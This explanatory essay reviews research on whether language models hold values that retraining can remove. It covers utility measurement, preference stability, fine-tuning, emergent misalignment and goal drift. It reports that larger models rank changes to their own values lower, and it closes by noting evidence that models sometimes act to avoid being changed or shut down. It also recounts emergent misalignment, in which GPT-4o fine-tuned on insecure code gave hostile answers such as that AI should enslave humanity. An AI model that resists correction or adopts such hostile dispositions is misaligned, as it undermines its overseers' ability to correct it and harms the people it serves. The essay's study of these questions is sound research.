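Developers can retrain a language model without its agreement, because its behaviour depends on its weights and anyone who has the weights can change them with more training. Experiments show clearly that training can change what models do, but the results are mixed on how long the changes last. The experiments also give little reason to be confident that the models had terminal values for the training to remove.

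Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, partly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

### Working out utilities from choices

The best-known attempt to measure what models value is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options because some models favour a particular letter.

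They then looked for the utility function that best fitted each model's answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18. The averages differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

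Utilities fitted to some of a model's answers predicted the rest, which wouldn't happen if the answers were arbitrary. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. Suppose working hard leads to promotion 70% of the time and not working hard leads to it 20% of the time. If a model values promotion at 10 and no promotion at 0, and values working hard only as a means to promotion, it should value working hard at 7 and not working hard at 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used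 unrealistic probabilities in the calculation, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

The larger models' rankings therefore have the structure of means and ends. But a model could produce the same rankings if it had learned from its training text that people approve of both hard work and promotion. A stricter test would be to tell the model that a firm awards promotions by lottery and see whether it stops preferring hard work.

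### How models rank a change of values

The same study measured how models ranked descriptions of having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had flipped. They measured the size of the flip by the gap between the model's utilities for the two outcomes. If a model valued a fall in poverty at 3 and a kayak at 0, coming to prefer the kayak would be a flip of 3, whereas a flip between a kayak and a horse might be only 0.6. They then checked whether the model gave lower utilities to futures with larger flips.

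Larger models were more likely to do this. Mazeika and colleagues call them less corrigible, but add that the results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

We would expect this ranking from a realistic agent, which judges a future change by its current values. We would also expect it from a system trained on human writing, since people often write about how terrible it would be to stop caring about what matters most to them. The experiment can't distinguish a model protecting its values from one that has learned what people say about losing theirs.

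### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's rankings hardly changed. But other researchers have found that less superficial changes matter a great deal.

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral option. The model chose the neutral option every time, but when they removed that option, it favoured some countries over others.

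Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by finding that a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever order the options are in. Their method counts this as a 50–50 split, so a model can still express indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o may also have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about whose life is worth more. Still, if a value disappears when the model has a third option, it is weak evidence of a bias that would guide the model's actions.

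The task a model is doing also affects its preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that traded 10 of one thing for one of another in a neutral setting might trade 4 or 25 when writing a Reddit post.

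Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences carry over to slightly different cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

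| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows steadily with scale. Letting a model reason before it answered made more difference than using a larger model.

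These inconsistencies may be systematic. Chawla, Thompson and Young studied seven models with public weights in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They found that a single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of such cycles, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better. Nora's preferences among three flats formed a cycle for a similar reason.

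Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, but their result still complicates the idea of rewriting a model's values. Suppose 60% of a model's answers come from a ranking that puts honesty first, and 40% from one that puts kindness first. If fine-tuning raises the honesty-first share to 90%, the answers will change a lot, but both rankings will still be there. Developers might think they had given the model a new value when they had only made an existing pattern more common.

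### Retraining a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tried to rewrite the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, who voted for the outcome they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on about 10,000 questions so that its answers matched the votes.

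Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 new questions, removing about two-thirds of the disagreements. The model's political preferences also became visibly less one-sided. But the new questions used the same format and the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so they are a limited test of how far the change spread.

A harder test is whether a model acts on its preferences when it can answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option it had given the highest utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. They take this to mean that the model still largely used its utilities after fine-tuning, but it chose something else most of the time both before and after. The largest models they tested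 chose their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise rewrite, in which researchers trained an open model to have a particular degree of risk aversion. They then estimated the model's risk aversion from choices that had not appeared in training, and the estimates were accurate for both target levels they tried. The result applies when the model answers immediately, with a single token (a word or part of a word). It is an open question whether the preference would persist if the model reasoned first.

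It also seems to matter when developers introduce a value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. They found that early fine-tuning on example answers largely set these values, and that later training on comparisons between better and worse answers rarely changed them much. With artificial comparisons designed to express particular values, different training methods produced different outcomes from the same data.

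### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, whereas the original gave none. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

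The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that it did not occur when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a security class. The code could be just as flawed in both cases, but only the examples without that explanation suggested that its author was willing to harm the user.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation based on a pattern of internal activity that is present before any fine-tuning and resembles a harmful character the model can play. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

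If this is right, training on the insecure code makes the model more likely to act like a character it had already learned from human writing, rather than giving it a new terminal value. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report evidence that fits this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later produce misaligned answers. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved. Some researchers favour the persona explanation, while others point to the intentions implied by the data or to features of the training process.

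Emergent misalignment may also be easier to avoid than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined models at several points during fine-tuning and found that the broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early removed the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the performance on the task. Stopping early was less reliable with medical training data, where it avoided a related spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

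### How long a change lasts

A model may quickly lose a new behaviour that it seems to have learned thoroughly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models towards one kind of output, such as positive film reviews, and then towards the opposite. The more examples a model had seen in the first round, the faster it initially lost the behaviour in the second. The decline slowed as the model approached its behaviour after pre-training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pre-trained on more data.

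Ji and colleagues compare this to a stretched spring. In their explanation, pre-training influences the weights much more than fine-tuning does because it uses far more data, and further training disturbs the effects of fine-tuning first. This explanation doesn't involve goals, though the word "resist" in their title could suggest an agent guarding them. A model could revert in this way without preferring its old behaviour or knowing that anyone had changed it.

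Emergent misalignment can be unstable too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that researchers could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. The results depended heavily on apparently minor properties of the training data, so the same fine-tuning method might make a change look permanent in one experiment and easily reversible in another. In the persona experiments, by contrast, editing the weights after fine-tuning failed to remove the harmful disposition. Researchers can't yet reliably predict whether a change will be easy to reverse.

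An agent can also stop pursuing a goal during a long task, even though its weights don't change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this by giving models a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted somewhat. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the task.

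Newer models may do better or worse. Either way, a goal assigned in a prompt is more like an employee's assignment than a terminal value. An agent that loses track of the goal may have forgotten its task while its values stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's utilities for a sample of outcomes barely changed as they added more software-engineering material to the prompt.

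### Whether a model has values to lose

If a model's measured utilities reflect what it wants, offering it a highly ranked outcome should motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first confirmed that the models had consistent rankings, which predicted an average of 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

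Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding a strong appeal for effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could do better work when pushed. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect on the models' work, which got worse when the cause was harmful.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing quality is only one thing a preference could affect. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. But the driver's desire for chocolate made her get into her car, while the models' rankings in the sponsor experiment had no detectable effect on how well they worked. Retraining could change such a ranking completely without interfering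 with anything the model was trying to achieve.

Statements about retraining have the same weakness. Developers release models with reports called system cards, some of which now record what a model says about its own situation. Trhlik and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic card in which a model's preferences in a welfare scenario varied substantially with who asked and how. If a model objected to retraining when a sympathetic interviewer asked, and accepted it when a developer did, neither answer would be good evidence of a terminal value.

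What models do may be better evidence. Hudson cites growing evidence that models may sometimes act to avoid being changed or shut down. Such a model might be protecting a terminal value, but it might also be trying to finish its task or imitating fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. Researchers could cancel the task and see whether the behaviour stops. They could also block one route to the outcome the model seems to want and see whether it finds another, as the driver did when she ordered a pizza. If the model kept pursuing the same outcome in many settings without being told to, there would be a much stronger case that retraining could take away something it valued.
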